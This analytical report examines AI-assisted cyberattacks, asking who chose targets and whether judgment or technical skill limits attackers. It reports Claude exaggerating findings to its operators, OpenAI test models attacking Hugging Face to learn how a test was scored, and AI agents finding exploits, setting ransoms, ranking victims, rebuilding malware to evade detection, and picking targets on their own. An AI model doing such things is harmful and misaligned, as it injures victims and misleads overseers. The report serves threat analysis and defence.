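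People chose the targets. An operator entered a target into a program the attackers had built, and the program directed Claude to attack it. Claude explored the target's systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Later in the attack, the group also required a human operator to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to take. Claude had much more freedom to decide what information to gather, and it mapped networks and picked out valuable systems with little guidance.

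The human reviews were short. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes approving what to steal. People accounted for at most about 14% of the time in these examples, but time is a poor measure of how much they decided, since two minutes is enough to call off an attack.

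But an operator who spends two minutes reviewing four hours of Claude's work has to rely heavily on Claude's summary of it. If the operators accepted almost every recommendation, then Claude was in effect making these decisions too. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected one.

They had good reason to check, because Claude often exaggerated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

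People also seem to have controlled the timing. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hackers mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Software can run overnight, so these hours suggest the campaign moved only as fast as people approved each step.

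### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were skeptical of Anthropic's report of an AI-assisted attack. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the dispute over the 90% figure. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the report "made up" and others accused Anthropic of overstating the incident.

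Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces outsiders could check, and said existing tools could already do what the company described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

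Easterly's objection is a good one. Anthropic bases its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which measure activity. By these measures, a thousand routine scans probably count for far more than one choice of victim. Klein himself said that people built the program that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He thinks the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

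This dispute is mainly about how much work Claude did. None of the critics CyberScoop quoted disputed that people had picked the victims.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, this case is a poor guide to how spies normally use AI. But Anthropic has since caught a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude too, so the Chinese hackers may have thought it was the best tool available.

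### GTG-2002: AI helped set the ransom

A few months earlier, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 had left more of the decisions to Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says this person stole data and threatened to publish it, and may have attacked at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of login points for remote staff, and the criminal opportunistically attacked organizations that turned out to be vulnerable. The criminal had also written a file of standing instructions for Claude, including rules on which targets to prioritize. Claude was therefore at least partly applying the criminal's preferences, although Anthropic describes AI as making strategic decisions about targeting.

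Claude made more of the decisions about what to steal and how much ransom to demand. It chose which data to copy and read the stolen financial records to work out ransoms. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from a victim, such as blackmailing the organization, selling its data, or blackmailing individual donors.

Claude could read the victim's own accounts, so it had better information for setting a ransom than a gang that looks up a company's revenue in a commercial database. But a plausible ransom is easy to produce, and Anthropic reports only what the criminal demanded, not what anyone paid, so we can't tell whether Claude's ransoms were too high or too low.

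The attackers' goals may explain why they delegated such different decisions. GTG-1002 was targeting particular organizations, and a careless step could have set it back badly. A bad decision by Claude mattered little to GTG-2002, which could replace any victim with another.

### An attacker who asked AI to rank the victims

In early 2026, another attacker used a hacked server as a base and left a detailed record there. OALABS Research, a malware research group, recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, along with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies (*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*).

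The attacker decided where the AI would look by giving it ranges of internet addresses and lists of domains, HEAL Security reports. After that, the instructions were often vague. Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and collected passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

The attacker then asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen information might bring. Claude ranked the companies by projected dollar amount in a report it called "Goldmine."

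The invented ransomware group faces almost the same problem with its 40 companies, so this is unusually direct evidence that attackers want AI's help choosing targets. It doesn't show that the help was good, because nobody knows what each company would have paid.

### Spies, students and activists in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that AI worked with much less supervision than before, but that people had "retained the decisions that matter most to them." They were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the AI's work.

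GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them connected to Ukraine, diplomacy or military drones. Anthropic says a person made each targeting decision, although AI helped build the lists of people to phish. Claude did much of the other work, and when security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

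The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude had the idea of going through a supplier.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who worked alone, chose victims for political reasons. The activist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. Claude helped write the exploits and manage the attack, but the activist didn't need its help to decide whom to target.

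A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used to attack hotel booking and financial technology companies, then decided to target the AI industry to get access to an unreleased Claude model, which the criminal never got. The campaign attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. AI agents did much of the work, but the criminal chose the goal.

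Hackers linked to the ShinyHunters crime group left more to chance. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code, so the victims were whoever had made that mistake. The hackers tested what they found and graded some of it by resale value. Once inside a network, they often gave Claude only a general goal, such as retrieving data, and didn't understand the network themselves. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

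GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, divided target selection between its AI system and its human members. The members gave the system some industries to start with, and it used the findings from each round of reconnaissance to add targets for the next. The group targeted about 50 organizations around the world, but the members chose only some of them for their own hands-on work. Anthropic says those victims were all in China, though this is a little hard to reconcile with its report that the group also took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

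Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of danger. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step.

### Who set the scope of "fully automated" attacks?

An attack can run without people and still depend on strategic decisions that people made beforehand. In one example from Google's September 2026 threat report, AI agents took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out a campaign to collect passwords in bulk, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. But CyberInsider reports that the attacker had supplied a prompt and a set of predefined instructions. A person therefore gave the agents at least their starting point, and the six hours probably don't include the time spent writing those instructions.

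In November, Google said its analysts had found what they believe was the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, which they call exploit_agent, looks for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, and attacks systems that still have the flaw.

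People built this system, and one of its files had instructions in Russian on where to enter the keys for the AI models. The victim data that investigators found pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto doesn't report who chose them. The operators may have limited the system to France, which would mean that people made the most important targeting decision. Or the system may have attacked any website with a flaw it could exploit, and investigators may have found a server that held only the French results. The narrow range of victims makes a human choice somewhat more likely, but it may also be narrow because websites of this kind use the same software.

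The system's timing didn't require much judgment either. A flaw becomes less useful to an attacker each day after an update fixes it, because more organizations install the update. A programmer can therefore write a fixed rule to act quickly, without the AI having to assess whether waiting would be better.

Cisco's security research team, Talos, found a toolkit called Hephaestus that can run unattended, from reconnaissance to lasting access. Its operators used it in several campaigns, mainly in Southeast Asia. The toolkit divides the work among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks. No single agent is given the overall goal, according to Talos, so the strategy had to come from whoever designed the system.

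Another attacker in the same research gave an AI agent a list of apps to attack and let it work through them on its own. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw money. The attacker chose the targets, but the agent seems to have decided how far to take the attacks without asking for approval at each step.

### A model that chose its own targets

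The clearest record of an AI choosing targets for a criminal comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On May 7, 2026, a hacker based in China gave a task to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the hacker in that session.

DeepSeek began with a flaw in one program and found 84 copies of the program online. When its attacks failed, it estimated that probably none of the 84 were exploitable and stopped targeting the program. It then compared ten families of software, looking for a flaw that was severe, widespread and easy to exploit. It chose n8n, a popular program for automating routine computer tasks.

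There were 25,209 copies of n8n in China alone. DeepSeek sampled about 100 and checked roughly 40. Three were running a vulnerable version, but the attack needed an online form that worked without a login. DeepSeek couldn't find one, so it never got in.

Some of this was good judgment. DeepSeek was right to abandon the first program, and sampling the 25,209 machines was a sensible way to save effort. Unit 42 thinks DeepSeek did in minutes what would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That estimate seems high for a search that ended with about 40 machines.

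However, DeepSeek chose software to attack rather than organizations. Unit 42 calls its targeting of Chinese systems indiscriminate, and it chose n8n for the flaw and the number of users, not for the value of any victim. In Herley's terms, it found a very large population to attack without first checking whether any of the targets were profitable. The initial task may also have told it to look in China.

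The same hacker did better with manual attacks, taking data from three organizations and running commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different flaws, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and AI judgment. But the hacker singled out one victim, a Malaysian government body, and kept returning to it for several days, while DeepSeek never gave any victim special effort.

DeepSeek's agent also exposed the operation. While carrying out one of the hacker's commands, it put the hacker's entire working folder, including target lists and logs, on the open internet. An attacker who lets AI make decisions also has to trust it to keep the operation secret.

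A model picked a specific organization to attack in July 2026. OpenAI models under test inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, held the answers to their test, and they attacked it. However, METR (2026) found that the attack seemed to be more about learning how the test was scored than about stealing answers.

### Does the attacker's own skill still matter?

Anthropic and Cisco Talos seem to disagree about this. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues argue that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, which means getting AI to link many steps into one continuous attack, rather than in technical skill. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second,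 although better detection may explain some of the increase.

The evidence for orchestration is weaker than this suggests. It comes mainly from one attacker, GTG-1002. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the study couldn't show how common it was among the other 831 accounts. The risk score also rises with the model's contribution to the harm, so attackers who hand more work to AI tend to score higher by design.

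AI can carry out a long attack even when the attacker chose the victim, so orchestrating an attack isn't the same as making its strategic decisions. The study doesn't record who chose the victims. Most of the accounts used Claude for narrower jobs. About 69% of the 832 accounts used it to develop malware and other tools, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. So for most accounts, Claude probably had few chances to decide where an attack should go next.

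Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Talos studied logs of hackers' conversations with AI, which the hackers had accidentally exposed online. One novice, who seemed to control almost 2,000 hacked Android TVs, got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic but couldn't fix it when it went wrong.

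Two users in the logs were looking for flaws that companies would pay them to report. The first, who appears to have been a legitimate researcher, told the AI exactly which systems to test, which kinds of flaws to ignore and how much the company paid for each level of severity. The AI helped produce more than 40 findings. The second gave the AI no direction on where to look. This user kept asking for critical flaws of every kind, told the AI to "be creative," and was frustrated with the results.

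The first user had made most of the strategic decisions before the AI started, and the second wanted the AI to make them. This may be why their results were so different. But the first user probably also had more technical skill and may have had an easier target.

The OALABS case is a counterexample, because an attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions still breached at least 14 companies. One explanation is that AI can get an unskilled person into poorly protected networks but doesn't help them much with anything harder. Anthropic and Talos also measured different things. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic scored how worrying each account was, whereas Talos judged how well the attackers' projects worked and gave no overall figures. These cases don't settle whether judgment or technical skill limits attackers, since experienced hackers usually have more of both.

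### Who decided what

The table covers the cases with enough detail to compare. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the question.

| Case | Who chose the victims? | Who chose the way in? | Who approved going further? | Who decided what to take or demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | people | AI, with human approval | people | AI sorted the data, and people approved |
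| GTG-2002, data extortion | AI scans found them, and a person wrote the priorities | AI | mostly AI, under standing instructions | mostly AI |
| OALABS case | a person supplied addresses and domains | mostly AI | a person set the goals | AI estimated ransoms when asked |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | people | people and AI | people directed the AI | unclear |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | mostly whoever had exposed a password or key | people and AI | mostly AI, toward goals people set | people made the demands, and AI found much of the data |
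| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | AI expanded the list, and people chose where to work by hand | people and AI | mostly people | unclear |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | a person | people and AI | partly AI | a person set the goal |
| Attacks on a list of apps (Talos) | the attacker | AI, using a set method | apparently AI | apparently AI |
| exploit_agent (Google) | unclear | AI | AI | unclear |
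| DeepSeek session (Unit 42) | AI, after an initial task | AI | AI | it never got in |

Attackers were most likely to choose the victims themselves and to let AI choose how to break in. This could be because they trust AI more with technical work, or because choosing victims takes so little time that automating it would gain them little. The reports record what attackers delegated but seldom why, so they don't show which explanation is right.

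### What the evidence leaves out

AI companies see only what happens on their own products. When Anthropic says that a person entered a target, it can't know whether that person got the name from a superior, a newspaper or a different AI model. Attackers often use several models, and the hacker in the Unit 42 case had set up tools from at least half a dozen developers. Some of the choices listed as human in the table may therefore have started with AI.

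The attackers in these reports may also be unusually careless, since OALABS, Talos and Unit 42 all worked from files that attackers had failed to protect. A careful intelligence service that runs its own model on its own computers wouldn't appear in these reports. Such a service might keep people in charge of every important decision, or it might have an AI system that is much better at planning than any in the table.

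It is hard to tell which way this skews the results. Attackers who give AI more freedom may get caught more often, as DeepSeek's user did, which would make autonomous attacks look more common than they are. But an attacker who only asks a chatbot which company to rob may never attract attention, even though the answer determines the target.

The published cases aren't a random sample, even of the attackers who get caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. We therefore can't learn much about how often AI picks victims by counting the rows in the table.

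The models in these cases were also weaker than the best ones available by late 2026. Anthropic's September report found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, and the attacker in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Attackers may have chosen victims themselves partly because these models exaggerated their findings and made careless mistakes. If so, attackers might delegate more of that choice to better models.

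## Is strategic judgment what limits attackers, or is it technical skill?

It depends on the attacker, and many are limited by neither. Most criminals already know of more software flaws and have more stolen passwords than they can use, so better exploit writing alone wouldn't help them much. They may be held back by a shortage of skilled staff, a lack of safe ways to collect money, or fear of arrest, rather than by poor judgment.

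### How a bottleneck works

The stages of an attack happen in sequence, so one slow stage can hold up the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large ransomware group can obtain access to 200 companies a month, assess 20 of them and complete six intrusions. Two in three victims pay, so it collects four ransoms. If the group doubles its access to 400 companies, it still assesses 20, completes six intrusions and collects four ransoms, and the extra access expires unused.

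| | Accesses | Companies assessed | Intrusions | Ransoms collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Twice the accesses | 400 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Twice the assessments | 200 | 40 | 6 | 4, but probably larger |
| Twice the intrusions | 200 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Twice the intrusions, but the group can launder only five ransoms | 200 | 20 | 12 | 5 |

The group is limited by how many intrusions it can complete. Assessing more companies doesn't raise that number, but it lets the group choose its six victims from a longer list, which can be worth a lot.

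Suppose the ransoms that companies would pay average $100,000 and follow an exponential distribution, so most companies would pay little and a few would pay a great deal. Six companies picked at random would be worth $100,000 each on average. The best six out of 20 would be worth about $215,000 each, the best six out of 40 about $283,000, and the best six out of all 200 about $443,000. With perfect judgment about all 200 companies, the group would earn roughly twice as much as it does now from the same number of attacks. No real gang judges this well, and in the Dutch police data, for example, a victim's revenue didn't predict whether it would pay.

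People who call strategic judgment the bottleneck could therefore mean that attackers can't make enough of these decisions, which limits the number of attacks, or that they make them badly and so earn less from each attack. Only the first is a bottleneck in the strict sense. In the example, judgment isn't the bottleneck, but it still greatly affects the group's income.

Bottlenecks also move, as in the Golden Gate Institute for AI's phishing example. If AI raised the group's intrusions from six to 60, its rate of assessing companies, 20 a month, would become the bottleneck unless it stopped assessing them.

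Unused work tends to pile up in front of a bottleneck, like the group's 180 unassessed accesses. Researchers can look for similar backlogs in real data.

### Most known flaws go unused

Known software flaws are one example. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the figure a year earlier at 1.9%, and it was as high as 2.7% in late 2023.

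The 495 include flaws published in earlier years, so 1.4% isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports a stricter count from Google, which found evidence of attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws published between January and August 2026. Microsoft's October update shows a similar gap. It covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

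Attackers don't use most exploits either. VulnCheck tracked exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. That year it also listed 884 newly exploited flaws, just under half of them from 2025. So attackers had used at most about 4% of the 2025 flaws that had exploit code. Some of that code was AI-generated and didn't work, though.

These figures are good evidence that most attackers aren't held back by a shortage of known flaws, but much weaker evidence of what does hold them back. Many flaws were never worth exploiting because they are in software that few people use or give an intruder very little. An attacker who has a reliable way into a popular product also doesn't need a hundred more. The unused flaws may therefore be ones that attackers have no use for, rather than ones they haven't got to yet.

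Some evidence also suggests that exploit skill still matters to ransomware gangs. By VulnCheck's count, 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days, meaning before a patch was available. About a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so some criminals had exploits that others couldn't easily copy. But these figures are shares of flaws, not attacks, and they leave out gangs that log in with stolen passwords.

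### What the Conti leak shows

The leaked chats of the Conti ransomware gang are some of the best evidence of how criminals divide up the work. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published almost two years of its internal messages. Krebs on Security reports that the gang had between 65 and somewhat over 100 employees and concentrated on companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. (Its victims in the Dutch police data had a median revenue of only about €31 million, so it can't have been very strict about this.)

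Conti put effort into researching its victims. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes specialists who looked up a company's industry and revenue so that the ransom demand would be high but realistic. They and the negotiators earned 0.5% to 1% of each ransom, which suggests Conti thought their work affected the size of the ransom. In one negotiation, a middleman friendly with the gang passed on an offer of $1 million, then suggested searching the stolen documents for insurance papers and bank statements before bargaining further.

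However, these specialists mostly started work after Conti had encrypted the victim's data. By then it was too late to choose a better victim, so their judgment could only improve the ransom demand.

Most of Conti's staff worked outside research and negotiation. Check Point Research identified eight main groups, of which one did the research and negotiation, one did the hiring, and six did technical work, such as writing malware, checking that security products missed it, and taking over victims' networks. Conti's recruiters complained that they were swamped with unsuitable candidates. The people who took over networks were on call even at New Year, because a delay could give a victim time to notice the break-in.

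In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) traced $31.2 million of Conti's spending through Bitcoin addresses in the chats. At least $21.9 million (70%) went to salaries. They also identified about $104 million in known or likely income for Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk. The spending and income figures don't cover the same period, but Conti could probably have paid for more good people if it had been able to find them.

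Conti therefore looks like a company short of skilled workers, mostly technical ones. Only some of these people looked for new flaws, so this is evidence that exploit writing alone didn't limit the gang, but weaker evidence that strategic judgment did. With ten more people who could take over networks, Conti would probably have attacked more companies, even if its managers had chosen targets no better than before.

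### Why government operations are hard

Scholars of military hacking have argued for years that people and organization matter more than code. Smeets notes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) that more than 40 countries have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and argues that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. Smeets considers people the most important part. A cyber command needs people who can find flaws and write code, but also linguists, lawyers, strategists and "targeteers," who nominate targets and estimate the collateral damage.

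Smeets also thinks zero-days get too much attention. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, said that for large corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days.

In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets says he thinks untargeted attacks are easy, but it is hard to produce a specific effect on a specific target at a specific time. He compares hacking to theft. Anyone with a hammer can steal a handbag from a parked car on a dark street, but stealing one from a particular car at 2 p.m., while someone is driving it, takes a completely different operation.

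Slayton reaches a related conclusion in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which examines the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's centrifuges. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are usually simple and defenders manage their systems poorly. The summary adds that attacks get harder as operations become more complex, and that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Jon Lindsay also argued in a 2013 article on Stuxnet that such weapons favor strong states over weak ones because they are so complex to build.

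The argument that exploits aren't enough for an ambitious government operation is strong, but it relies heavily on Stuxnet, one of the most demanding attacks ever carried out. It also isn't the consensus. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors attackers, though they are divided.

"Organization" also covers much more than strategic decisions. The Stuxnet team built a copy of part of the Iranian plant, using centrifuges that had belonged to Libya, and tested its code on them. This was mostly engineering work. AI that could do the work of testers and translators would make a cyber command more capable even if its commanders chose targets no better than before.

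### Exploit skill did keep people out

The best evidence that technical skill has limited attackers comes from RAND, an American research institute. In an earlier experiment, RAND gave novices and people with a security background up to eight hours to work on hacking challenges, with chatbots from August 2025 to help. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

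In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the same challenges with AI agents from April 2026. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

Technical skill was clearly a barrier for people who couldn't pass the harder challenges in eight hours, and by April 2026 AI had mostly removed that barrier. Strategic judgment wasn't the bottleneck for a novice in 2025, because a novice who had chosen the perfect victim still couldn't have broken in.

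But the technical barrier was never complete, because unskilled criminals could already run attack programs written by others or buy access from a broker for around $1,000. The challenges also supplied a vulnerable, undefended target. A novice with an AI agent can now get through more of the technical work but still has to decide what to do with the result. Anthropic and Cisco Talos disagree about how much the attacker's own skill matters at that point.

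### Could attackers just attack everyone?

Attackers may not need good judgment about whom to attack if attacks become cheap enough. In Herley's model, choosing victims well is most valuable when a failed attempt is expensive. If AI let the invented group complete 200 intrusions a month instead of six, the group could attack every company it had access to, and its skill at choosing the best six would hardly matter.

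Some attackers are already moving in this direction. The AI system that Google described in November 2026 turns new patches into attacks without human involvement. Earlier that year, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many systems at once.

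That exploit also shows the limits of this approach, because it bypassed a second login check but required a valid username and password first. Criminals without passwords couldn't have used it, however cheap it was.

Attackers who go after everyone also get in each other's way. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. After the flaw became public in February 2026, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within a week, according to Markovic. Six groups that break into the same companies can't all collect a full ransom from each one, and their attacks alert other companies to install the patch.

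When attempts are cheap, criminals who will take money from anyone can make many of them instead of selecting targets, provided they can handle that many victims, but a spy service that wants the emails of one particular ministry still has to select its targets.

### Is planning the easy part for AI?

Even if strategic decisions limited human attackers, they might not limit AI for long. The newest models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no planted route, so they can already plan a long technical operation. Some of the research Conti paid people to do was also quite simple. A language model can look up a company's revenue and industry in seconds and search stolen files for an insurance policy.

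In the invented example, the easiest improvement might well be to have AI assess all 200 companies instead of 20. The AI wouldn't have to be as good as an expert, because rough but useful estimates for every company would let the group spend its expert time on the 20 most promising ones.

The counterargument is that long software tasks mostly have clear feedback, so a model can correct its mistakes as it goes and developers can train it on the results. Target selection has no ground truth, so an AI system can't easily learn good judgment about it from practice. It may not need that practice, though, if general knowledge of business and politics is enough.

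Google Threat Intelligence Group expects AI to do research and routine work, freeing human attackers for the "higher-order strategic elements" of a campaign. That fits the attacks described so far, in which people usually kept control of target selection. Hardly anyone has measured how well AI selects targets, so this pattern doesn't show that AI would be bad at it.

### Money, arrest and motive

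Getting paid and avoiding arrest may limit attackers more than either strategic judgment or technical skill. Criminals have to turn a ransom into money they can spend, and every transfer leaves a record. Gray and colleagues found that more than 90% of the payments they identified to Conti came through two sources, the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini and one they couldn't name, partly because their method looked for payments from such sources. But they also found that Conti's staff had many of their salaries sent to exchanges that check customers' identities, which gives police a good place to start identifying them.

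Some of Conti's employees wrote that they were afraid and wanted to quit. In early 2022, the Russian authorities arrested 14 people from REvil, Conti's main rival. Better exploits wouldn't have helped either group. Choosing victims more carefully might have, but only by attracting less attention.

Smeets points out that the German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate before they can carry out attacks, and that some NATO units have never carried out a real one. As a result, the units get little practice and have more trouble recruiting and keeping good people. Their shortage of skill comes from a legal limit, so a better AI model might change very little.

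Other people who could attack have no reason to. We can't count the people who could shut down a hospital but don't want to, so it is hard to say how much motive limits attacks. Motive probably matters more as attacks require less skill. When only a few thousand experts could carry out a serious attack, nearly all of them had well-paid legal alternatives. Once anyone with $20 can carry one out, a much smaller share of the people able to attack will have such alternatives.

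### What the rise in zero-days can show

The number of zero-days exploited in 2026 is a rough test of whether exploit writing was the bottleneck. If it was, cheap AI exploit writing should have led to many more zero-day attacks, but it should have made little difference if attackers already had more ways in than they could use.

Google counted 78 exploited zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026). In Google's later figures, the average rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026. This moderate increase of roughly 40% came in a year when the number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August.

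Other counts don't show it at all. Garrity reports that attackers were using 28.93% of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication in 2025, and 23.43% in the first half of 2026. This measure is close to Google's definition of a zero-day. Given the total number of exploited flaws in each period, the count fell slightly, from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to about 116 in early 2026. Rapid7 found that the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40 in the second quarter.

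| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | exploited zero-days per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August) |
| VulnCheck | flaws exploited by the day of publication, per half-year | about 128 (2025) | about 116 (January to June) |
| Google | all exploited flaws published that year, per month | about 11 (2025) | about 18 (January to August) |
| VulnCheck | all newly exploited flaws, per half-year | about 450 (July to December 2025) | 495 (January to June) |

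The more interesting change may be the rise in exploited flaws that already had a patch. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about three a month in 2025 and between six and seven a month in 2026. These figures are approximate because Google rounds its monthly averages. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly turn known flaws into exploits.

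Attackers are getting faster too. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Rapid7 reports a fall from 8.5 days to 5 days for serious flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The two measures cover very different sets of flaws, but both fell by more than 30%.

This suggests that technical labor limited some attackers, particularly those racing to exploit a known flaw before companies installed the patch. A shortage of zero-days doesn't seem to have limited most attackers.

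However, the test is weak. Attackers had very little time to react, because RAND's agents date from April 2026, while VulnCheck's figures end in June and Google's in August. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the 2026 counts will probably grow. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its counts cover only the cases it has tracked, and it is most likely to miss the most careful spies.

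Defenders also have AI, and attackers can't use a flaw as a zero-day if Microsoft finds and fixes it first. Without AI, there might have been fewer zero-days because attackers were less capable, or more because defenders were less capable, and the counts don't distinguish between these effects.

These figures also count flaws rather than victims, so a zero-day used against one ministry counts the same as one used against thousands of companies. If AI had helped every gang choose victims who paid twice as much, the figures would be the same. They are therefore some evidence about exploit writing but almost none about strategic judgment.

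### The bottleneck for each kind of attacker

Criminals who attack anyone with a particular weakness need little judgment about individual victims. Technical work does limit them to some extent, since AI that turns new patches into exploits faster will probably let them reach more people. But each victim is worth little, and the next limit is likely to be turning thousands of break-ins into money without getting caught.

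Gangs that choose which companies to extort have mainly been short of people who can take over a network by hand. That shortage has limited the number of attacks, while the gangs' judgment has affected how much each attack earns. If AI takes over the hands-on work, these gangs will have to either assess many more companies or stop being selective. Better judgment would probably matter more to them than to other criminals, although their ability to collect and launder ransoms would still limit how much they earn.

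Spies usually get their targets from their government, so target selection isn't what limits them. They may need technical skill to get into a well-defended ministry, and a zero-day can be decisive when persistence fails. Their hardest strategic decisions are which supplier or employee to go through, how long to stay quiet, and which of a million stolen emails to read. AI could help a lot with reading the emails, but it is less clear that it could judge when to stay quiet.

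For saboteurs, learning how the target's systems work seems to be harder than writing exploits or choosing the target. The group that attacked Ukraine's power grid had an obvious target and got in with phishing emails, but it needed months to learn how the control systems worked, and its most destructive attempt still failed. Saboteurs also need leaders willing to accept the consequences, which may be the main reason such attacks are rare.

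## How could an AI system's strategic judgment be tested?

The cleanest test would be to invent a population of organizations, hide what each is worth to an attacker, and see whether an AI system picks more valuable targets than a simple rule. Researchers could also replay past campaigns, compare AI plans with experts' plans, run randomized trials, or study records of misuse. Researchers have used versions of all five designs on related problems, but nobody seems to have published a score for how well AI makes an attacker's strategic decisions.

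### Why judgment is hard to score

Unlike a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the choice of a victim has no answer key, and waiting to see how the choice turns out takes too long. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, say the ideal way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but the wait can last months or years. By then, the model would be out of date. The results of an attack are also hard to measure. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that the value of military hacking has been hard to prove partly because there is no accepted way to quantify its effects.

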